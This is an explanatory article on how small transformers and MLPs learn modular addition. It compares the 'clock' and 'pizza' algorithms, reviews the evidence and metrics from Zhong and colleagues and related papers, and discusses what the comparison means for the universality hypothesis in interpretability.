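# Clock and pizza circuits for modular addition: two algorithms or one?

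## How small networks learn to add on a circle

The clock and the pizza are two proposed descriptions of how a small neural network adds numbers that wrap around, as the hours do on a clock face. This operation, called modular addition, adds two whole numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number n (the modulus) and keeps the remainder. With n = 12, 8 + 6 gives 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms or two views of the same one. The answer matters beyond arithmetic because modular addition has become a standard test case for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a network's weights and activations to work out what computation it performs.

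In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the network each number as a separate symbol, with no digits and no order, and later experiments follow the same pattern. For n = 59, the modulus in most of the experiments under dispute, the addition table has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries. The experimenters train the network on some of these entries and test it on the rest. The network can memorize the entries it has seen, but to fill in the others it has to learn some of the structure of addition.

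### The networks

Most networks in this literature are one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They process a sum in four steps.

The first step is the embedding, a learned table that holds one vector, usually of 128 numbers, for each possible input. The network looks up the vectors for a and b, and every later step works only on these vectors.

Next, each of the attention layer's four heads computes a weighted sum of the vectors for a and b. The layer adds these sums to the vector already at the position where the network will give its answer. In an ordinary transformer, the weights also depend on a and b, so a head multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained both ordinary networks, which they called trainable-attention networks, and uniform-attention networks,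 in which every attention weight is fixed at 1. Uniform attention does little more than add the vectors for a and b.

The result goes to a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes its own weighted sum of the 128 numbers, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and it is the only nonlinear step in a uniform-attention network. A final matrix then turns the 512 outputs into n scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

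A plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) has no attention. It looks up the two embeddings, combines them, and passes the result through one or more ReLU layers to produce the logits. It can either add the embeddings or concatenate them into one vector of 256 numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) calls these two versions MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. MLP-Add closely resembles the uniform-attention transformer, and Zhong's group notes that its constant-attention model can be viewed as an MLP.

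Training starts from random weights, and an optimizer adjusts them all in small steps to favor right answers over wrong ones. Most of the transformer experiments described here also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero and so discourages solutions that need large weights. A number called the seed determines a run's random choices, most importantly the initial weights, so two runs that differ only in seed can finish with different weights.

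### Numbers as angles

A circle suits this task because it wraps around just as the sums do. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number. When k = 1, the numbers from 0 to n − 1 are evenly spaced in order around the circle, and n lands back on 0. Turning from a's position by b's angle gives the position of a + b. If the sum exceeds n, the turn passes 0 and ends at the sum's remainder after division by n. Storing a position takes only two coordinates, cos(2πka/n) and sin(2πka/n), so a vector of 128 numbers has room for many circles.

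The frequency k is the number of times the wave cos(2πka/n) repeats as a runs through the n inputs. It also sets the step between consecutive numbers on the circle. With n = 59 and k = 17, each step is 17/59 of a turn, or about 104 degrees. The order around this circle looks scrambled. For example, 7 is right beside 0, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is two full rounds of 59 plus one. Addition still works, because the angle of a + b is still the sum of the two angles. Because 59 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 58 gives each of the 59 numbers its own position. Frequencies k and 59 − k produce mirror images of the same circle, which leaves 29 distinct frequencies. With a composite modulus, some frequencies put different numbers at the same position. With n = 12 and k = 2, for example, 1 and 7 share a position, so they cannot be distinguished on that circle alone.

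Neurons further into the network also respond in waves. Suppose a neuron's input varies with a as cos(2πk(a − s)/n). The input is greatest at a = s, and the shift s is called the neuron's phase, which is sometimes written as an angle. A group of neurons can share one frequency k but have different phases that together cover the whole circle.

A network benefits from using more than one circle because a single circle often gives the right answer a logit only slightly higher than those of the closest wrong answers. Once the network has computed the angle of a + b, a natural score for a candidate answer c is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which equals 1 when c is right and is less than 1 when c is wrong. With n = 59 and a single frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.994, so the network needs very large weights to give the right answer a high probability.

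A network can separate the right answer from close competitors by adding waves of several frequencies. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works through this for n = 113. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is close to zero, while the right answer's total is 2. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but well below zero at frequency 52. All the waves peak together only at the right answer. With the five frequencies that the network used, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the candidate that is off by 16 scores about 2.6.

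Some networks rely on one frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found them only at the extremes of the training settings they searched, and attributed their rarity to their poor margins.

### Circles in a network that had grokked

The networks developed this geometry without being designed to, and researchers found it while studying something else. In 2022 Power's group reported that small transformers sometimes begin to generalize long after they have memorized their training data, an effect they named grokking. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, accuracy on the training entries was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen entries took nearly a million steps to catch up. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition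 and saw the numbers arranged in a ring, but they did not work out how the network used the ring.

To explain the delay, Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon learned the training pairs but did poorly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to near 100%. The researchers then applied a Fourier transform to the embedding table, splitting its variation from number to number into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had appreciable weight, whereas an arbitrary table would spread over all of them. The later parts of the network made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each corresponding to a circle on which the network had placed the numbers.

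Two checks link the circles to the network's answers. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form given above, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. When the experimenters deleted those five frequencies from the logits, the network failed, while deleting everything else slightly improved its performance. In their account, the network turns addition into rotation by multiplying the coordinates of a and b according to the trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Zhong's group later named this algorithm the clock.

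The circles also explained the delay. The network had memorized the training data by about epoch (one pass through that data) 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs the circular mechanism grew, but performance on unseen pairs hardly changed because the memorized answers still interfered. Test accuracy jumped only once weight decay had removed them. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, though a network that Power's group trained on division had grokked without weight decay. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, which the more efficient circuit wins because of weight decay.

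Later work has confirmed that these networks depend on waves. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) retrained the same kind of transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 written in two artificial languages. In all 100 networks they analysed, removing the selected waves lowered accuracy by at least 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result does not show how the networks combine the waves. Riemenschneider and Frank also cite other researchers who found related wave-like and helical representations of numbers in full-sized language models, where they play a causal part in addition.

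Networks do not always learn a circle, however. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, but only 34% of them had embeddings that passed a strict test of circularity. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The debate over clock and pizza circuits concerns the networks with circular embeddings.

### Why it matters whether networks agree

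Taking a network apart in this way is slow manual work, and its value depends on how far the results carry over to networks that nobody has examined. The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that they do carry over. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) state it in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, came from image recognition, where neurons that respond to curves appear in several architectures.

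Biologists can study cells in general because cells in different species have much in common. If every species had its own unrelated organelles, biologists might study only a few important species. Similarly, if universality holds in its strongest sense, interpretability researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If universality mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concludes that without universality, the field should spend less effort on small models and more on automated methods that can interpret large ones directly.

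The same authors distinguished two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share common principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits. They trained MLPs and transformers on seven tasks, two on modular addition and five on related group operations, and concluded that only the weak form holds. All their networks used variants of one algorithm, but the building blocks each network used (for modular addition, the frequencies) changed with the random seed. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, but it relies on this study and so adds no independent support.

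Networks that use different frequencies differ only mildly, since anyone who understands the algorithm at frequency 14 also understands it at frequency 35. Zhong and colleagues reported a more serious difference. When they changed the architecture and training settings, networks learned qualitatively different algorithms for the same sums from the same training data. If they are right, even weak universality is doubtful on one of the simplest tasks available. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the concern that, if small networks trained on a single task can share nothing, a large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for the same task.

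Researchers on both sides agree that the circular networks place numbers on circles at a handful of frequencies and get the sums right. They disagree about how the networks get from the embedding to the logits. According to Zhong and colleagues, networks with trainable attention tend to multiply coordinates, which adds the two angles (the clock), whereas networks with uniform attention average the two points and use the direction of the midpoint (the pizza). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and their colleagues argue in both later papers that the two kinds of network carry out one abstract scheme, with equivalent internal geometry.

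## The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues build their case on a comparison of two networks, Model A and Model B. Both are one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the table, over 20,000 epochs. They differ in their attention: Model A has uniform attention and Model B has ordinary trainable attention. Both end up adding every pair correctly, and both place the numbers on circles. According to Zhong's group, however, Model A then follows the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock. (One sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section swaps these labels. It is a slip, since all the measurements in the paper treat Model A as the pizza.)

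Both algorithms start by placing the numbers a and b at the same points on a circle. For a circle of frequency k, the angle between consecutive numbers is w = 2πk/n, so a sits at (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b at (cos(wb), sin(wb)). The algorithms differ in how the network then combines the two points.

### The clock: multiply the coordinates

The clock algorithm does what a person does in working out that a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 will end at 1. It adds the angles. A network holds only the coordinates of the two points, not the angles themselves, so it needs the trigonometric formulas for a sum:

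cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Every term on the right is a coordinate of a times a coordinate of b, so the clock needs multiplication. Zhong's group points to attention as the part of the network that can multiply.

The result is a point on the circumference at the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum land on the same point. On a twelve-hour dial, 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 11 + 6 all land on 5, so the original pair cannot be identified from the point alone.

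In the last step the network scores each candidate answer c. It takes the dot product of the new point with c's own position: it multiplies the two horizontal coordinates, multiplies the two vertical ones, and adds the results. The same kind of identity reduces this to

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score is 1 for the right answer, whatever the pair. The difference a − b appears nowhere in the formula.

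Nanda and colleagues had already found these intermediate quantities in their network for addition modulo 113. The matrix that maps its neurons to its logits uses almost entirely ten directions of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity along each direction.

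### The pizza: average the points

The pizza algorithm works inside the circle. It takes the midpoint between a's position and b's, which requires only addition and halving. The midpoint's coordinates follow from the sum-to-product identities:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

Both coordinates of the midpoint contain the factor cos(w(a−b)/2), which depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. Dividing out this factor leaves a point on the circle at the angle w(a+b)/2, half the angle of the sum. The midpoint's direction therefore depends on the sum, and its distance from the center depends on the difference.

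The direction is ambiguous because the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the center from the half-angle when cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative. On the twelve-hour dial, the midpoints for 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 12 + 5 point towards half past two, while those for 11 + 6, 10 + 7 and 9 + 8 point towards half past eight. All six sums equal 5 modulo 12, and all six midpoints lie on one line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line. The points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite slices, which gave the algorithm its name. With n = 59 there are 118 slices, each about three degrees wide.

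To add the numbers, a network has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle turns half the sum's angle into the full angle. It also removes the ambiguity between opposite slices, because two directions half a turn apart become the same direction when doubled.

Absolute values can do this doubling approximately. For any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

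The expression |cos t| − |sin t| equals cos 2t at every multiple of 45 degrees and stays within about 0.17 of it in between. Multiplying |cos t| − |sin t| by |cos t| + |sin t| gives cos²t − sin²t, which is cos 2t. Since |cos t| + |sin t| always lies between 1 and 1.42, |cos t| − |sin t| has the same sign as cos 2t everywhere and roughly the same size.

Now let t be w(a+b)/2 and write the midpoint as (x, y). Subtracting |y| from |x| gives approximately

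|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b)).

The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees, |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2, gives the matching sine:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin(w(a+b)).

The network now has a point at the full angle of the sum, but at a distance from the center that still depends on a − b. The last step is the same dot product as in the clock, and it gives

pizza logit = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

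A ReLU layer can easily compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong's group found that real networks use a more elaborate combination of neurons to get the same result. They also considered a shortcut in which the network takes the absolute value of the midpoint's dot product with (cos(wc/2), sin(wc/2)). This would also pick the right answer, but its logits follow a different pattern, and they report that networks do not commonly use it.

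Zhong's group sees the operations each algorithm requires as the key difference between them. The clock requires products of the inputs, while the pizza requires only sums and absolute values. The group reasons that networks may be more likely to learn the pizza if training does not particularly favor multiplication.

### Why the extra factor is no accident

Zhong's group shows in Lemma A.1 that, for a whole class of recipes, no choice of weights avoids the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. If a function of two angles x and y is a weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, and is symmetric (swapping x and y leaves it unchanged), then it equals cos((x−y)/2) times some function of x + y.

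In the proof, symmetry forces the two cosines to have the same weight, α, and the two sines to have the same weight, β, so the function is α(cos x + cos y) + β(sin x + sin y).

Each of the two brackets is a multiple of cos((x−y)/2), by the sum-to-product identities. Factoring out this cosine leaves an expression that depends only on x + y.

With x = wa and y = wb, this function covers every input a neuron can receive from one circle when the network has only added the two embeddings. The weights α and β change only the part that depends on the sum. Every neuron that takes input from the circle therefore receives a weak signal when a and b are nearly opposite on it, and if the neurons have no biases, this reduces their ReLU outputs by the same factor.

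The lemma applies only to the signal before the first nonlinear step, and a later step could in principle boost the weak signals again. Zhong's group points out that a network built from absolute values can be symmetric overall and still behave asymmetrically over small ranges of its inputs, since |x| + |y| equals x − y when x is positive and y is negative. They nevertheless saw the factor in their trained networks. Because many different sets of weights produce it, they define a pizza by the pattern in the logits rather than by any particular wiring.

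### How several circles rescue a weak pair

The pizza algorithm fails completely when the two points are exactly opposite. On the twelve-hour dial, the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) all have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8, 10 and 0. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but some pairs come close, and for these the factor falls to 0.027.

Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The inputs a = 40 and b = 11 differ by 29. On the circle of frequency 3, this puts them 171 degrees apart, almost opposite each other, so the factor is only 0.08. On the circles of frequency 17 and 44, they are 128 and 134 degrees apart, and the factors are 0.44 and 0.39.

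With frequency 3 alone, the right answer would score 0.0798 and the best wrong answers 0.0793, a gap that slight errors in the weights could easily reverse. If all three circles count equally, the right answer scores 0.91 and the best wrong answers, 16 and 27, score 0.70. This gap is still much smaller than for an easy pair such as a = b. All three factors are then 1, so the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94.

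Each circle has its own weak spot, as the factors for a few differences show:

| a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Right answer's total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

Numbers that differ by 2 are almost opposite on the circle of frequency 44 but close neighbors on the circle of frequency 3. No difference is weak on all three circles, and the total never falls below 0.90. For the clock, the total would be 3 in every row.

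Applied exactly, the pizza formula gives the right answer the highest score for every pair modulo 59, even on a single circle. But for some pairs the lead over the next-highest score is tiny, and a trained network follows the formula only approximately. The formula therefore gives a testable prediction of which pairs a damaged network should get wrong first.

### Evidence from the two networks

Zhong's group first compared gradients, which measure how a logit changes in response to a small change in one of the embeddings. In a pure clock, the logit for c increases fastest when a's point moves in the direction w(c−b) or b's point moves in the direction w(c−a). These directions coincide only when a = b. In a pizza, the two gradients always coincide because the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings. When the group plotted the two sets of gradients against each other, the points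 fell on the diagonal for Model A and generally off it for Model B.

This is evidence against coordinate multiplication in Model A, but only weak evidence for the pizza algorithm in particular. With uniform attention, Model A's design makes its gradients nearly symmetric whatever it learns. A network that averaged the points and then rescaled the midpoint to full length would also have symmetric gradients, but it would have the logits of a clock.

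The logits themselves are more telling. For the right answer, c equals a + b, so cos(w(a+b−c)) is 1 and only the disputed factor remains. Zhong and colleagues therefore laid out the right answer's logit for all 3,481 pairs in a grid, with a − b along one side and a + b along the other. In Model A, pairs with the same difference had roughly the same logit, and the logit changed from one difference to the next. Model B showed no such pattern. (They later condensed the gradient and logit comparisons into two summary measures, in order to classify many networks automatically.)

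When a network uses several circles, the factors overlap and blur the pattern. The researchers isolated one circle at a time with a procedure they call circle isolation. They computed the principal components of the embedding table, the directions in which the 59 vectors vary most, and found that the components come in pairs: the first and second span one circle, the third and fourth another, and so on. They then replaced the embeddings with versions that kept only one pair and left the rest of the trained network unchanged.

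On a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b. Its logits varied with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong's group suggests that Model B adds the angles almost perfectly, so that all pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, but that its final scoring step becomes uneven without the other circles. This is a conjecture, though it fits the finding that pairs with the same sum got the same logit.

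Model A answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, whereas Model B reached 100% with three. Zhong's group concludes that networks run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, and that the copies compensate for one another's errors. The 91.4% figure should be treated with some caution, because the paper also gives 99.7% for Model A's three main circles and does not reconcile the two. The higher figure may come from deleting the other circles but keeping the small remainder of the embedding, which a cut to six components would discard. If 99.7% is the fairer figure, the two models hardly differ in overall accuracy on three circles, and the argument must depend on where the single-circle errors fall.

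The most exact test measured how much of the variance in Model A's logits each formula explained. The researchers ran it for each isolated circle, using all 205,379 logits (59 × 59 × 59).

| Frequency of the isolated circle | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

Once the frequency is known, each formula has only two adjustable parameters, its overall level and scale, so a fit above 99% is strong evidence that the pizza formula describes these circles.

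The clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance in a perfect pizza model's logits, so the 75% is not evidence that Model A is partly a clock. The two formulas overlap because they share the term cos(w(a+b−c)). Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. This figure follows from the pizza formula's extra factor. Over all distances, the factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, and (2/π)² divided by 1/2 is about 0.81.

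The overlap also makes the earlier evidence for the clock look stronger. The 95% that clock formulas explained in Nanda's network is well above the 81% they could explain, at most, in a network made of pure pizzas.

A sharper way to tell the two apart is to fit the clock formula first and then measure how much the pizza formula adds. Sager and colleagues found that adding the pizza formula increased the explained share of variance by 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, but by no more than 0.0012 for their own trained networks. These were plain ReLU networks with two hidden layers that add modulo 31 and receive the two inputs side by side instead of summed. A network can therefore clearly have or lack the pizza's signature.

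### Accompanying pizzas

Model A's embedding contained three more circles, which Zhong's group calls "accompanying pizzas." They are a different kind of evidence because they make sense only as a repair for the pizza's weakness on pairs of numbers that are half a turn apart. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles, which doubles the angle between any two numbers. A pair half a turn apart on the main circle is therefore a full turn apart on the new one, which puts both numbers at the same point. For instance, 40 and 11 are 171 degrees apart at frequency 3 but only 18 degrees apart at frequency 6.

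The mathematics is simpler here than for an ordinary pizza. At double frequency, the midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a−b)) · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))),

where w still belongs to the main circle. The direction is already at the full angle of the sum, so no further doubling is needed. A dot product with c's position on the main circle, with its sign reversed, then gives

accompanying logit = −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

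For a nearly opposite pair, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the accompanying pizza's factor, −cos(w(a−b)), raises the right answer's score by almost 1, while the main pizza adds almost nothing. For a pair of close neighbors, the accompanying pizza lowers the right answer's score, but the main pizza's contribution is large. If the accompanying pizza has half the weight of the main one, the combined factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| − ½cos(w(a−b)), always lies between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas the main pizza's factor alone ranges from almost 0 to 1.

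Zhong and colleagues isolated each accompanying circle in Model A and found that this formula explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance in the logits. By the end of training, however, the accompanying circles contributed little to accuracy. The network still answered 99.7% of pairs correctly without them, and only 16.7% with them alone. The low figure is unsurprising because these circles lower the right answer's score for about half of all pairs.

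The researchers suspect that the accompanying pizzas are left over from an earlier stage of training. In their account, the main circles grow out of favorable initial weights, the accompanying ones form early to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and weight decay later shrinks whatever the network doesn't need. Another uniform-attention network gives this some support. After 600 epochs, one of its circles already showed a similar pattern, and removing that circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, a larger loss than in the finished Model A.

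In other networks the repair stays in use to the end, which complicates the case for two algorithms. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 uniform-attention transformers with different seeds on addition modulo 59. In about 84% of the neurons, the second-strongest frequency was exactly twice the strongest. The phases of the doubled waves supply the minus sign in the formula above, and Yip's group derives a contribution from these waves that has the same form as an accompanying pizza.

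In the network that Yip's group studied most closely, the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula for only 86%. Zhong and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on Model A's isolated circles. Yip's group then split the ReLU function into two parts, since ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. For the logits that came from the absolute-value part alone, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance and the clock formula for 85%. The network does average the two points and double the angle, and the doubled frequencies then fill in most of the dip that a pizza leaves at nearly opposite pairs.

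Training settings may explain why the repair survived here but faded in Model A. Yip's group used a weight decay of 0.01 and Zhong's used 2, which fits the idea that strong weight decay prunes the extra circles. The comparison is only suggestive, because Yip's runs were also half as long.

The result complicates defining a pizza by its logits. By that standard, the network that Yip and colleagues analyzed is closer to a clock. Yet its attention is uniform, so it never multiplies a's coordinates by b's before its neurons, and its absolute-value step produces a pizza's logits almost exactly.

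## How attention and width were found to select the algorithm

To find out which settings lead to which algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks besides Model A and Model B, varying the strength of attention and the size of the network. There were too many to inspect by eye, so they reduced the gradient comparison and the logit comparison to one number each and recorded both for every run.

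### Two scores for a trained network

Gradient symmetricity measures how alike a logit's sensitivities to the two input embeddings are. Let Q be the logit for candidate c on inputs a and b, and let E(a) and E(b) be the two embeddings. With ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b) for the gradients of Q with respect to the two embeddings, the score is

gradient symmetricity = average over triples (a, b, c) of the cosine of the angle between ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b).

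Gradient symmetricity runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two gradients always point the same way. To save time, Zhong's group averaged it over 100 random triples out of the 205,379 possible.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. Let L(a, b) be that logit. For each difference d, take the standard deviation of L over the 59 pairs with a − b = d, average these 59 values, and divide by the standard deviation of L over all pairs:

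distance irrelevance = (average over d of the spread of L at difference d) / (spread of L over all pairs).

The score lies between 0 and 1. If the logit depends only on the difference, all pairs in a group have the same logit and the score is 0. If the difference doesn't affect the logit, the logits in each group vary about as much as those in the whole table, and the score is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues treated scores from 0 to 0.5 as typical of a pizza and scores from 0.5 to 1 as typical of a clock.

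The table sets the two trained models beside the values that follow from the exact formulas.

| | Model A | Model B | Exact pizza | Exact clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | 100% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | undefined |

In an exact clock, the cosine between the two gradients is cos(w(a−b)) on each circle, which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's 33% is too far from zero to be explained by sampling only 100 triples, so by this score Model B is not a pure clock.

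The undefined entry reveals a weakness in distance irrelevance. An exact clock gives every right answer the same logit, so the spread is zero and the formula becomes zero over zero. For a real clock, the score measures only the small variation that remains. The score also does not depend on the size of the spread. A network whose right-answer logits varied only between 20 and 20.1, but strictly according to a − b, would score 0 like a perfect pizza, even though its logits would be almost the same as a clock's.

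When the two scores conflict, Zhong's group uses distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a pizza. High gradient symmetricity rules out a clock but does not establish a pizza, because networks with non-circular embeddings also have symmetric gradients.

### Turning attention down by degrees

Models A and B differ in having constant or learned attention, with nothing in between. To fill the gap, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α, a number from 0 to 1 that the experimenter sets before training. If M is the matrix of attention weights that a head computes and J is a matrix of the same size filled with ones, the network uses

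M' = αM + (1 − α)J.

At α = 1 this is ordinary attention, as in Model B, and at α = 0 it is the uniform attention of Model A. (The paper's main text has the identity matrix in place of J. That must be a slip, since with the identity the answer position would receive nothing from a when α = 0. The appendix has the matrix of ones.)

In ordinary attention, a head's weights on a and b at the answer position add up to 1, so the weight on a can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At an attention rate of α = 0.5, the blended weight on a can only lie between 0.5 and 1, and at α = 0.1, between 0.9 and 1. The attention rate therefore limits how much a head can vary its weights with the input, and this variation lets attention multiply.

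The group ran three sweeps. All drew the attention rate at random between 0 and 1.

- One-layer transformers of width 128.
- One-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of width got about the same number of runs.
- Transformers with two, three or four layers, all of width 128.

Width here means the length of the embedding vectors, but other parts of the network grow with it. Every network has four attention heads, each with a quarter of the width, and a ReLU layer with four times as many neurons as the width, which gives 128 neurons at width 32 and 2,048 at width 512. The group trained the networks with the same recipe as Models A and B and discarded the minority of runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on the unseen pairs.

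### Where the boundary lies

Among one-layer networks of width 128 with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates mostly scored as pizzas and those with high rates as clocks. Zhong and colleagues call this change a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to ice. In the second sweep, the change occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks.

To draw the boundary, they sorted the runs by two yes-or-no tests: whether gradient symmetricity was above 98%, and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. They then used logistic regression to estimate the probability of a "yes" from each run's attention rate and width. The boundary is the line where "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

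The cut-off is 0.6, but the typical ranges for the two algorithms are separated at 0.5, so a network scoring 0.55 is classed as pizza even though its score is in the clock range. The group describes the boundary as almost linear, but ordinary logistic regression can only produce a straight line, so evidence that the true boundary is straight or sharp has to come from how the runs scatter around that line.

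Uniform attention makes the gradients nearly symmetric by design, so part of the rise in gradient symmetricity at low attention rates is weak evidence of a choice between algorithms. The fall in distance irrelevance at those rates is better evidence of a change in what the networks learn, because the design does not guarantee it.

Pizzas, clocks and the transition between them still appeared when the group added an equals sign after the two numbers, gave the two input positions separate embedding tables, or replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function of the same general shape. With separate tables, the network often lined up the two sets of circles by itself. In one pizza the match was imperfect, and the right answer's logit peaked at a difference about ten steps from the usual one.

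### Networks between the two

Most of the circular networks had either low gradient symmetricity, as a clock should, or low distance irrelevance, as a pizza should. The rest may be hybrids. McCracken and colleagues credit the 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues with showing that clock and pizza circuits can coexist in one network. That paper does report networks that run several algorithms in parallel, but the parallel circuits it describes most closely are of one kind, such as the three main pizza circuits in Model A. The evidence for true mixtures is therefore weaker than for either pure type.

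Each score is a single number for the whole network, so a network with one clock circle and one pizza circle could score the same as one in which every circle behaves in an intermediate way. Isolating the circles one at a time would distinguish these cases.

A network can also shift from one pattern to the other during training. Zhong's group tracked a network with full attention and saw an early pizza-like dependence on a − b that gradually disappeared.

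### The explanation and how far it was tested

Zhong and colleagues explain the boundary by the relative strength of the attention mechanism and the linear layers, which only take weighted sums. Strong attention lets the network multiply, which favors the clock. When attention is weak, the linear layers have more influence, which favors the pizza. Widening the network strengthens the linear layers because their outputs become longer vectors, whereas an attention weight remains a single number.

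This is plausible given the set-up. Each head's attention weights on the two inputs have a fixed total, so the head can vary only one number at the answer position. Four heads give four such numbers at any width, while the number of neurons grows sixteenfold between width 32 and width 512.

The group tested the explanation by extrapolation. If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should be able to learn a pizza even with ordinary attention. They trained transformers of width 1,024 at α = 1 and, "after several tries," obtained a circular network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, both clearly in the pizza range.

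This result disproves the rule that trainable attention always leads to a clock. It is much weaker evidence that wide networks prefer pizzas, because the group does not report how many tries it made or how the others turned out. Width also changed the embeddings, heads and neurons together, so the sweeps do not isolate which of them moves the boundary. A direct test would hold the width fixed and vary the number of heads. If the explanation is right, extra heads should bring the boundary back down.

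### The networks outside the main plots

The main plots show only circular networks, which are a minority of the networks that reached full accuracy. Circular embeddings appeared in 34.31% of the successful one-layer networks, and in 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Zhong and colleagues' claim that the clock and the pizza dominate applies only to circular networks. They left the methods used by the other successful networks for future study.

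In some of these networks, the embedding's main direction of variation was close to a straight line once the numbers were suitably reordered. In others, the embedding traced a three-dimensional curve resembling a Lissajous figure, the looping shape made by plotting one wave against another of a different frequency. Non-circular networks appeared both at low attention rates and in deeper networks, so the filter may remove more networks from some regions of the diagram than from others. The plots are noisier without the filter.

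The filter is a score called circularity. For each of the embedding's first four principal components, it measures the share of variance carried by the single best-fitting wave, then averages the four shares. A network counted as circular if it scored at least 99.5%, so even if three components were perfect waves, the best-fitting wave for the fourth had to carry at least 98% of its variance. Models A and B both scored around 99.8%.

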